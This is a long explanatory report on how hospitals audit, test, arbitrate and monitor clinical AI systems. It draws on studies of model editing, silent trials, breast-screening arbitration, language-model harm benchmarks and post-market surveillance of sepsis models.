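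Other editors might have chosen differently. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model of loan repayments. Five thought that one odd-looking stretch of a curve made sense, but two of them still flattened it. One participant worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

The tool's designers tried to limit this danger by making edits visible and reversible. The tool records the time of each edit, lets the user note the reason, and shows how the edit changes accuracy for all patients and for chosen subgroups. The edit for patients over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms.

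Editors can also choose the smallest change that fixes a problem. In a model that predicted which children would be treated for sepsis, the risk curve rose and fell as breathing became faster. A straight line would have removed the dips, but it would also have removed a plateau at moderately fast breathing rates. These rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who do not need sepsis treatment. The physician instead used a setting that changes the curve only as much as needed to stop it from falling.

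A log lets other people challenge an edit, but testing the model on the same records cannot show whether the edit was right. Removing the asthma effect should make the pneumonia model slightly less accurate on those records, so a good edit and a bad one can both lower the test score. To tell them apart, developers need records from patients who received different care, or an outcome that depends less on care.

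### Altering an image until the output changes

For an image model, a saliency map shows which part of an X-ray affected the output, but not what about that part mattered. Developers can investigate this with counterfactual images. They use a second, generative model to make small changes to an image until the first model's output switches, for example from "benign" to "malignant". Physicians then compare the two versions and describe the differences.

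Researchers later used this method to audit software that classifies skin lesions. Dermatologists who compared the images found that the software relied partly on features they also use, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion. It also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not affect the diagnosis.

Obermeyer's team used a similar method on heart tracings to find the slurring that no cardiologist had described. The method can therefore reveal possible discoveries as well as shortcuts, but a physician who sees an unfamiliar difference cannot tell from the images alone which it is. The generative model may also change several features at once, so researchers still need to test each one separately, as the X-ray researchers did by swapping the letters between images.

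Physicians who compare images by eye might not discover that a model is using a signal they cannot see. For example, models have recognized patients' race from X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell what they were looking at.

### The medical algorithmic audit

The medical algorithmic audit, a procedure that Xiaoxuan Liu and others published in 2022, combines hazard analysis with tests of the model. The auditors consider what errors the system could make in its clinical task, map the parts of the system that could contribute to them, and work out how the errors would affect patients. They then test for those errors and decide how to limit the harm.

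*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an error from a failure mode. An error can happen once, while a failure mode is a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions, which produces similar errors repeatedly. The paper lists exploratory error analysis, subgroup analysis and adversarial testing as ways to look for failure modes.

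In exploratory analysis, people look for patterns in the system's mistakes. This can reveal mistakes that no doctor would expect, such as missing a fracture in which the pieces of bone have moved far apart. Subgroup analysis measures performance separately for groups such as women, older patients or people scanned on one type of machine. Adversarial testing uses inputs chosen to make the system fail.

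Subgroups are often too small for good test results to be reassuring. If a system makes no errors on 20 patients from a group, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 14%. Auditors also need to know which groups to examine, and the records must show which patients belong to them.

Even a large subgroup analysis would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the predictions for asthmatics matched the records. An auditor would have found the problem only by asking how hospitals had treated those patients, or what would happen if the model's output changed their treatment.

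### Stress tests and other hospitals

A stress test shows how a system behaves on difficult inputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives as examples scans with severe metal artefacts, which implants can cause, and anatomy outside the range of the training images. The guide says researchers must document such tests before the system can influence care. These tests find weaknesses that someone has thought to test for, and they show whether the system gives a confident answer when it should give none.

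Researchers can test a language model by adding irrelevant details or false information to a question. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *GAPS*, a set of 92 questions on lung cancer. On questions about what to do for a particular patient, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.62 out of 1. Irrelevant details lowered its score only to 0.60, but a false statement lowered it to 0.33. A doctor whose question contains a mistaken diagnosis might therefore get advice that builds on the mistake. The scores come from only 17 questions, and other language models graded the answers.

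Developers can also test a model on patients from another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues did this by testing their COVID-19 models on X-rays from Spain. Such validation can expose a model's reliance on local equipment, record-keeping or types of patient, but not on anything the hospitals have in common. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals, so the asthma effect could well have appeared at another hospital too.

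Many products on the market have little evidence of this kind. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 36 products that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence of their efficacy, and eight had only one validation study. Of the 131 studies the reviewers found, 38% were independent of the manufacturer.

In 29 of the studies, researchers used human readers as the only reference standard for the software, so they could not have recognized a correct finding that the readers had missed. Only 35 studies reported which version of the model they tested.

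### Safety benchmarks for language models

Nobody can list all the advice a language model might give, so researchers ask it about a fixed set of cases and check how dangerous its answers would be if a doctor followed them exactly.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built one such benchmark from 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or referring the patient, 4,249 in total. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

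The physicians rated the options, and another language model graded the models' answers by matching each one to the list. In a check of 1,410 judgements, this grading model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

One study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before they answer. Depending on the system, the answers contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

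This matters for preventing harm because a doctor sees nothing surprising when an answer omits something. In one case, a patient with melanoma had had a severe reaction to an infusion, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose under close monitoring. A doctor might well question that. If the answer had been sensible but left out an urgent test, only a doctor already thinking of that test would have noticed.

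The systems would probably harm patients less often than these figures suggest. The grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The cases came from outpatients with puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems, so the results may not apply to hospital wards.

Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case, changing details that specialists said should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants. A developer who tested only one version of each case would have overestimated how reliable the system was.

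Doctors can also introduce omissions. In a randomised study by the same team, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for some of these cases. They did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out its appropriate recommendations. Including all of its recommendations would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. A benchmark that tests only the software cannot measure these omissions.

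Models also differ in what they leave out. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (usually, making a risky activity such as drug use less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. In a different type of scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 0 and DeepSeek averaged 1.6. A hospital that chose a model by its average score could still get one that leaves out essential advice for a particular group of patients.

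A separate test uses questions that patients ask. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and others in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 such questions. All of these benchmarks score written answers, so they may not detect unsafe steps taken before a correct diagnosis.

### Silent trials

Benchmarks and old records contain cases that someone has selected or cleaned up. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the system on live data from its own patients, with its delays and gaps, but hides the outputs from the staff treating them.

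At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers tested a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and later compared them with the actual stays. Because nobody had acted on the predictions, they could not have influenced the outcomes used to check them.

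Silent trials can expose serious problems before doctors receive a model's predictions. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side on which the obstructed kidneys tended to be, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

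The results can also support a safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS trust first ran its X-ray software with the outputs hidden. The trust used the findings to adjust the software's settings and prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires.

Hospitals run these trials inconsistently. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 studies from 891 articles. Most reported technical performance measures, and few checked the system's outputs against a clinical reference standard. An AUC alone does not show which patients the system got wrong or whether a clinician would have been surprised.

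Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The international project CANAIRI is preparing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants the trials to become mandatory. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review, also found that methods vary and have no common standard.

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond, because they never see the output. In the earlier calculation of P1, it could help estimate how often the system is wrong in an unexpected way, but not how often clinicians would accept those errors. It would also miss the asthma rule, because doctors would still be admitting asthmatics to intensive care during the trial.

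Researchers can reduce this last problem by measuring an early outcome that is closely related to the one that matters in the end, as *AI as an intervention* recommends. For pneumonia, they could use the "dire outcomes" described earlier, which include respiratory failure as well as death.

### Randomised trials

Researchers have to show clinicians the system's outputs to learn how they respond. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign clinicians or patients to the system or to usual care, then compare patient outcomes. The result includes the effects of wrong advice that clinicians followed and right advice that they rejected.

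The overall result can still hide a dangerous failure mode. Assuming the two groups in the Taiwanese ECG trial were equal in size, about 8,000 patients had doctors who received the warnings. If a fault affected 1% of them, or about 80 patients, and raised those patients' risk of death from 10% to 20%, it would cause about eight extra deaths. A benefit to everyone else could easily outweigh these deaths in the overall result. Researchers would find the fault only if they examined the system's errors separately.

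Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of AI, researchers should describe how they analysed such errors. Kale and colleagues note that reviews have found poor adherence to the guideline, and their own preliminary searches suggested that trial reports often do not mention adverse events. Patients in those trials may still have been harmed, because the researchers may not have looked for harm or may have left it out of their reports.

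Their 2024 paper is the protocol for a systematic review that would measure the problem. They had screened 11,913 papers and found 423 that needed a full reading. For each included trial, they plan to record the system's errors, the harm to patients in each group, and whether the researchers analysed subgroups. They also plan to compare how often the system was wrong with how often clinicians acted on the error. If software wrongly suggested a drug, for example, they would check whether anyone gave it. The protocol contains no results, so it does not show how common errors and harms are in these trials.

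### A worked protocol for one unexpected pattern

In the pneumonia data, a history of chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, and Caruana and colleagues did not determine the cause. The protocol below shows how a team could handle this pattern in a model meant to help decide which patients can go home. It combines the practices described above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

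1. Confirm the pattern in the data. The team refits the model on resamples, checks how many patients have a history of chest pain, and finds out what a blank or a zero means in that column. If the effect disappears in many resamples, it may be due to chance.

2. Look for a cause in treatment or recording. The team asks doctors whether they treat these patients sooner, then compares how quickly patients with and without the history received antibiotics or intensive care. The 46 features include no treatments, so this requires the original hospital records or newer data. Recording could also be responsible. If very sick patients could not answer questions about chest pain, for example, many of them would appear to have no history of it.

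3. Test the pattern elsewhere. The most useful hospital is one that treats chest pain differently, because a treatment effect should change there. The team also tries an outcome that depends less on care, such as respiratory failure. In a silent trial, it can check whether the pattern persists in current patients.

4. Decide whether to keep, edit or restrict.

| What the team finds | Decision for a model that helps send patients home |
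|---|---|
| The effect persists where care differs, and there is no sign of a recording fault | Keep it, and record the evidence for doctors who find it surprising |
| Faster treatment or a recording fault explains the effect | Edit the score to zero, or higher if there is evidence for a figure, and log the reason |
| The evidence is unclear or there are too few patients | Restrict the model, so that it does not label patients with a history of chest pain as low-risk |

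After an edit, the team repeats the subgroup and stress tests, because the change may have moved some patients across the threshold for going home. A slight drop in accuracy on the old records is not enough reason to reverse the edit. If the team restricts the model, doctors assess patients with a history of chest pain as they did before. The hospital then loses some of the model's benefit but does not send anyone home because of a pattern it cannot explain.

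## What should happen when the system and the clinician disagree about a patient?

Even after a model passes every check before release, its conclusions will differ from clinicians' for some patients, and someone then has to choose between them without knowing which is right. If the hospital has no agreed procedure, the choice depends on who is on duty and how busy they are. Breast screening has some of the best evidence on handling these disagreements, because programmes in which two people read each mammogram already needed a way to settle them.

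### Arbitration in breast screening

Four Hungarian clinics added an AI called Mia to their usual process, which Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) evaluated in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. The process had three steps:

1. Two radiologists read the scan without AI. If they disagreed, an arbitrator decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.
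2. If the decision was not to recall her but the software had flagged the scan, the scan went to an additional arbitrator.
3. This arbitrator looked at the scan with the suspicious areas marked and made the final decision.

The software could therefore prompt another look, but it could not recall a woman or cancel a recall. In seven months of live use on 15,953 scans, it flagged 1,186 that the radiologists had cleared. The arbitrators recalled 48 of the women whose scans it had flagged, and 11 had cancer. The recall rate rose from 7.7% to 8.0%, and the detection rate rose from 14.9 to 15.6 cancers per 1,000 scans.

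The arbitrators rejected 96% of the flags, so finding each extra cancer took about 108 extra readings. A stricter threshold might have been more efficient. In a simulation, it cut the flags to 457 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers.

During the pilots, the clinics told women the radiologists' decision, and an arbitrator later recalled some of them. In live use, the clinics waited for the arbitrator's decision before telling anyone the result.

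Kheiron, the software's maker, took part in the study. The results, published in November 2023, cover scans up to January of that year, so they could not include all the cancers that emerged before the women's next screening, normally two years later. Some of the rejected flags may have been correct.

Other programmes have used software to replace some of the human reading. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review, summarises two Swedish studies. In a randomised trial of 80,033 women, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and ordinary double reading found 5.1. Screening with AI recalled 2.2% of women, compared with 2.0%, and reduced the reading workload by 44.3%. In the other study, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. These early figures do not include cancers that appeared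 after the screening.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) compared two human readers with one human reader plus Google's AI. They used past scans of 45,602 women from two NHS centres in London and counted cancers diagnosed within 39 months. Twenty-two clinicians working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases, and the decisions did not affect the women's care. Google also took part in this study.

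After arbitration, the process with AI recalled 3.9% of women and found 7.8 cancers per 1,000, compared with 4.2% and 7.6 per 1,000 with two human readers. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the effect of arbitration depended heavily on when doctors had originally found the cancer.

| When doctors found the cancer | Two readers: recalled before → after arbitration | Reader plus AI: recalled before → after arbitration |
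|---|---|---|
| At this screening (352 women) | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screenings (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

Before arbitration, it looked as though adding the AI could catch early a third of the cancers that were originally diagnosed later. The arbitrators then overruled most of the recalls that would have caught them. In total, they overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were originally diagnosed only later.

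The clinicians also overruled the software on 2,307 women who did not have cancer, so about 96% of their decisions to overrule it were right. If they had not been allowed to overrule it, they would have found the 93 cancers but also recalled those 2,307 women.

Some of the 93 rejections were also more reasonable than they look. The researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the software had marked the wrong place. Arbitrators who found nothing suspicious there had good reason to reject the recall, even though the woman had cancer. In another 24 women, the software had marked only the right place and the arbitrators still rejected the recall. They could often compare the scan with an earlier one, which the software did not analyse, and may have been reassured to see no change.

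Warren and colleagues suggest that programmes could offer some women an earlier follow-up or a different kind of scan. This would suit cases where the arbitrators doubt a flag but cannot rule it out, since women in the NHS programme who are not recalled usually wait three years for their next screening.

### Predicting the disagreement

Arbitration begins after two readers have disagreed, but *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) proposes predicting disagreements in advance. A second model would predict when a radiologist will disagree with an AI, so that the screen can highlight those findings first.

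One study examined DrAid, a tool that looks for 21 findings on chest X-rays, using the records of 9,775 patients at a hospital in Vietnam. The radiologist's final report seldom differed from the software's output. The paper's text gives an average disagreement rate of 6.5% per finding, but the figures in its table average 5.3%. The rate was 1.2% for a collapsed lung and 15.4% for scarring.

The proposed system would sort each possible finding into one of four groups:

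- If it predicts disagreement about an urgent finding, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report.
- If it predicts disagreement about a less urgent finding, the screen shows the finding and the radiologist can add it.
- If it predicts agreement that a finding is present, the finding goes into the report automatically unless the radiologist removes it.
- If it predicts agreement that a finding is absent, the screen does not show it, but the radiologist can search for it.

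The radiologist answers a question about an urgent finding without seeing the AI's answer. If the radiologist contradicts the AI and another model rates the AI's output as trustworthy, the system sends the case to a second radiologist. The second radiologist would see neither earlier answer, only a neutral question such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung.

Sanchez and colleagues used weighted coin flips to simulate the model that predicts disagreement, rather than building it. They assumed that it would catch 80% of disagreements and wrongly flag 3% of agreements as disagreements. If 5% of the disagreements about urgent findings went to a second reader, the radiologists' workload fell by 4.8%. When the rate of wrong predictions rose to 10%, the workload increased by 12%.

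Wrong predictions matter because false flags can outnumber real disagreements. Among 1,000 findings with a disagreement rate of 6.5%, the model would catch 52 of the 65 disagreements. It would also wrongly flag 28 agreements at a 3% error rate, or about 94 at a 10% error rate. The workload figures also depend on the researchers' guesses about how long each task takes.

The bigger safety problem is that the system would direct the least attention to mistakes the software and the radiologist share, because it would predict agreement. One radiologist had read more than 99% of the X-rays, so a model trained on these records would learn mainly to predict when that person disagrees with the software, and it might work poorly for a colleague.

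### Letting the system's confidence decide

Under a deferral rule, the hospital decides in advance which cases the software can settle and which go to a clinician. If s is the system's score, a simple version is:

- use the system's output if P(system right | s) ≥ P(clinician right | s)
- otherwise, pass the case to the clinician

CoDoC, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, applies this idea to existing diagnostic software. To set the rule, developers need the software's score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. They then find the ranges of scores in which the software does better than clinicians and those in which it does worse.

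In this invented example, the score is the predicted probability of disease and developers have 10,000 past cases.

| Score | Cases | System right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 8,000 | 99% | 97% | System: no disease |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 1,500 | 70% | 85% | Clinician |
| Above 0.7 | 500 | 92% | 88% | System: disease |

If a patient's score is 0.62, the clinician makes the final decision, even though the score suggests disease. A patient with a score of 0.04 is classed as disease-free without a clinician reviewing the case. Over all 10,000 cases, the rule is right 96.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the software alone and 94.8% for the clinician alone.

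These percentages give every error equal weight. In the lowest range, all 80 of the software's errors are missed diseases. Suppose that 30 of the clinician's 240 errors in that range are missed diseases and 210 are false alarms. Using the software then avoids 210 false alarms but misses 50 more sick patients. If the hospital considers a missed disease more than 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm, it should send the cases in this range to the clinician as well.

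*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* shows a similar trade-off in real mammograms. The researchers used AI to score each suspicious area that readers had recalled, on a scale from 0 to 95, and tested a cut-off of 1 for dismissing it. This would have prevented 30.1% of false recalls but reduced the share of cancers detected from 96.7% to 91.1%, a loss of about 17 cancers out of 305.

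A deferral rule also offers little protection when the model is confident but wrong. A rule based on the pneumonia records would probably have let the model decide about many of the patients with asthma, for whom the model was most dangerous.

Software can also abstain, giving no answer when a case is too unlike its training data. The sepsis system partly does this by marking doses never seen in the records. When software abstains, the doctor decides as before, so the hospital still needs enough doctors for those cases.

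### What a second opinion costs

Asking a colleague is an obvious way to settle a disagreement, and hospitals already do this without AI. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting* (2022), Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues reported an audit of a weekly meeting at a breast unit in Bath. Over 18 months, staff at the meeting discussed 395 of 2,673 mammograms, including some on which both readers wanted a recall. They recalled 212 patients, of whom 51 had cancer, and sent the other 183 home or back to routine screening.

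If each discussion took three doctors four minutes, the 395 discussions would have used 79 hours of staff time. The audit did not report the actual time, and the doctors might have recalled some of the 183 patients even without the discussions.

AI can shift this work as well as reduce it. In the London study, replacing the second reader halved initial readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. However, the people who arbitrate may not be the ones whose time the software saves, and Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

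Hospitals must also decide whether the second person sees the first reader's opinion and the software's marks. The London arbitrators saw both, whereas the second reader in the Vietnamese proposal would see neither. A reader who sees neither provides more independent evidence, but could overlook a faint sign that the software had marked. One solution is for the reader to record an opinion first and then look at the marks.

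A disagreement about a patient in shock can't wait for a weekly meeting. In the simulated intensive care unit, many doctors asked for a senior colleague when they saw an unsafe recommendation. That is sensible if one is available, but a hospital that relies on it needs to know whom doctors can call at night.

### Correcting a system that keeps giving advice

In screening, a disagreement ends when the arbitrator decides. A language model that advises throughout a hospital stay will make another recommendation the next day, so doctors also need to know what it does after they reject its advice.

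Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, by replaying 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from the American database MIMIC-IV, and 108 written teaching cases. At each stage, they gave an AI system only the evidence available by then, without the doctors' opinions, and it recommended tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. They ran seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on the others.

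A separate language model rated every decision for medical soundness and possible harm. It had the patient's eventual diagnosis but was instructed to judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it. For a sample of 300 of the 1,289 replays, three people with clinical backgrounds also rated each decision, and a senior physician settled large differences. The researchers used these ratings to correct the language model's figures.

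Among the Chinese hospital replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out something urgent. A doctor who compared only the final diagnoses would have seen no disagreement in any of these replays.

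The 55.2% figure combines results from systems of very different quality. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, and 35.2% of those replays included a potentially unsafe decision.

#### Four responses to the same error

The researchers then returned to the first error in a replay and continued from there in four ways. The system received no feedback, a rejection that only told it to reconsider, a structured correction, or the same correction in ordinary prose. The correction stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians rated the next two stages for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

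| Feedback | Original error fixed | New unsafe element within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The prose version fixed 72.6% of the errors, so the format made little difference. Rejection alone worked little better than no feedback, which is a problem for software that gives doctors only "accept" and "reject" buttons.

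For every 100 errors, a structured correction fixed about 49 more than a bare rejection did, but it also led to about 10 more replays with a new unsafe element. Only 39.6% of the corrected replays had a sound next decision and no new unsafe problem in either stage.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. After a structured correction, 21% of the new unsafe problems were claims that the new evidence did not support, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. The difference fits their explanation, but these claims were only a minority of the problems.

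#### How far to trust the ratings

The language model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, more than twice the clinicians' 23.5%. Its agreement with the clinicians on this question was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm was 0.16, so the 55.2% depends heavily on who does the rating. The raters also knew the final diagnosis, which may have made earlier decisions look worse. The senior physicians who settled disagreements were also authors of the paper.

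The feedback experiment has further limits. The clinicians' ratings confirmed a real error in only 84 of the 150 cases, although the advantage of a structured correction was similar in those. A language model wrote the corrections. The clinicians considered 72% of them valid and thought 9% introduced a new risk, so corrections written by doctors might work better or worse. No patient received any of the recommended treatment.

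### What to settle in advance

A hospital can use these results to write its procedure before the first disagreement. The hospital needs to name the person who decides, set a deadline, specify what gets recorded and choose what happens if nobody decides in time. The table suggests answers for three cases. Nobody has tested these answers as a set, and the ten-minute limit is only an example.

| | Model rates an asthmatic with pneumonia as safe to go home | System recommends a vasopressor at normal blood pressure | Software flags a mammogram that two readers cleared |
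|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The admitting doctor | The intensive care doctor, who consults a senior colleague before following the advice | An arbitrator who has not read the scan |
| By when | Before the patient leaves | Within ten minutes | Before the clinic sends the result |
| Record | Predicted risk, decision and reason | Recommended dose, actual dose, blood pressure and reason | Marked area, decision and any later cancer |
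| If time runs out | The patient stays in hospital | Usual care continues, and the doctor checks again | The clinic holds the result and finds another arbitrator |

The record should include the opinion the clinician formed before seeing the output, if there was time to form one. Otherwise, a reviewer cannot tell whether the clinician agreed with the software or deferred to it. If a language model continues to advise, the clinician should also record the evidence for any correction and reconsider that correction when new results arrive.

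The defaults in the table favour the choice that is easier to reverse. A patient who stays in hospital unnecessarily can go home the next day, but a patient who is sent home when they should have stayed may die. This principle is harder to apply to sepsis, because waiting is also a treatment decision and the patient may deteriorate in the meantime.

Defaulting to usual care also means that clinicians will not follow a correct but unusual recommendation if time runs out before they can resolve the disagreement. If they repeatedly set aside the same recommendation for this reason, the hospital could ask experts to review it away from the bedside, and researchers could test it in a trial if the evidence looks good enough.

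## How are unexpected conclusions found and corrected once a system is in use?

A doctor who overrules a system changes the decision for only one patient. To learn that the system is wrong about a whole group of patients, someone has to review many cases together, and may have to wait months for the outcomes. Some faults appear only after release, because conditions change after developers test the system.

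*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Patient populations get older, treatments improve, and hospitals change how they measure and record data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, models built on earlier patients performed unpredictably, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes. In concept drift, the relation between patients' features and their outcomes changes, which is harder to notice. For example, if a hospital ran short of intensive care beds and began treating asthmatics with pneumonia on ordinary wards, the pneumonia model would receive the same kind of data and make the same predictions as before. But in the earlier invented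 example, the asthmatics' death rate would rise from 5% to 20%, and the hospital would discover this only by counting deaths.

### Warnings that prevent the outcome they predict

A system can also change the outcomes that people use to judge it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate if doctors received no warning. A system flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations.

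| | Doctors do not see the warnings | Doctors act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of deteriorations with a warning | 80% | 50% |

The system has spared 60 patients, but a manager who saw only the last two rows might switch it off.

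Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of warnings that looked correct was about 65% too low in relative terms, although the model had not changed. They propose a correction:

true share correct = observed share correct − E / P(warning)

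E is the change the system caused in the overall rate of deterioration. In the example, E is −60/1,000, or −0.06, and 20% of patients get a warning, so the true share is 0.10 + 0.06/0.20 = 40%.

To calculate E, the hospital must know how well the treatment works. If it believed that treatment prevented only half of deteriorations, it would conclude that 40 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, not 80. The corrected share would then be 20%, and the system would still seem to have got worse. Estimating the treatment's effect from hospital records is open to confounding by treatment, which Ansari and his colleagues acknowledge no test can rule out. Their method also covers only systems that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient.

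A hospital could instead withhold the warnings from randomly chosen patients. Random selection makes the patients with and without warnings comparable, but withholding warnings is hard to justify once staff rely on them.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death. If ten of those patients would otherwise have lived, monitoring would count ten fatal mistakes as correct predictions.

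### What hospitals can monitor

Hospitals can track four quantities, each of which reveals some problems and misses others.

| Quantity | A problem it can reveal | A problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A laboratory starts reporting results in different units | Asthmatics no longer get intensive care |
| Outputs | The system suddenly flags twice as many patients | It flags the usual number, but the wrong ones |
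| Overrides | Doctors start rejecting advice about one group | Doctors accept wrong advice |
| Outcomes | More patients die than the model predicted | Doctors' responses to a prediction change who dies |

A model's inputs and outputs are available immediately, but patient outcomes take time and may be incomplete. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tracked a readmission model every month by dividing actual readmissions by predicted readmissions. As they note in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, their records could miss patients who were readmitted to a different hospital. A ratio of 1 can also mislead, because a model that overestimates the risk for half the patients and underestimates it for the rest may still predict the right total.

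An overall error rate can also hide a sudden fault. Suppose a hospital uses a system for 2,000 patients a month, and it is normally wrong for 5% of them. Then a change in care makes it wrong for about half of the 20 patients with a particular condition. The overall error rate rises to about 5.45%, but chance often moves the monthly rate by that much, so nobody would have reason to investigate. Ten errors among those 20 patients, instead of the usual one, would be obvious, but only if the hospital already tracked that group.

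According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, regulators in the United States and Europe encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance, and many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor routinely. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release.

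### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When outside researchers tested the model on patients at different hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a warning based on the order may give them no new information.

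In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new version did better than the old one at every site, but its performance varied.

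| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score (out of 100) at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Warnings for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. The figures also depend on what researchers count. For the 60% in the table, they counted a case as detected if any score before the sepsis began was high enough. At Michigan, only 25% of the scores in the last four hours before sepsis reached the threshold.

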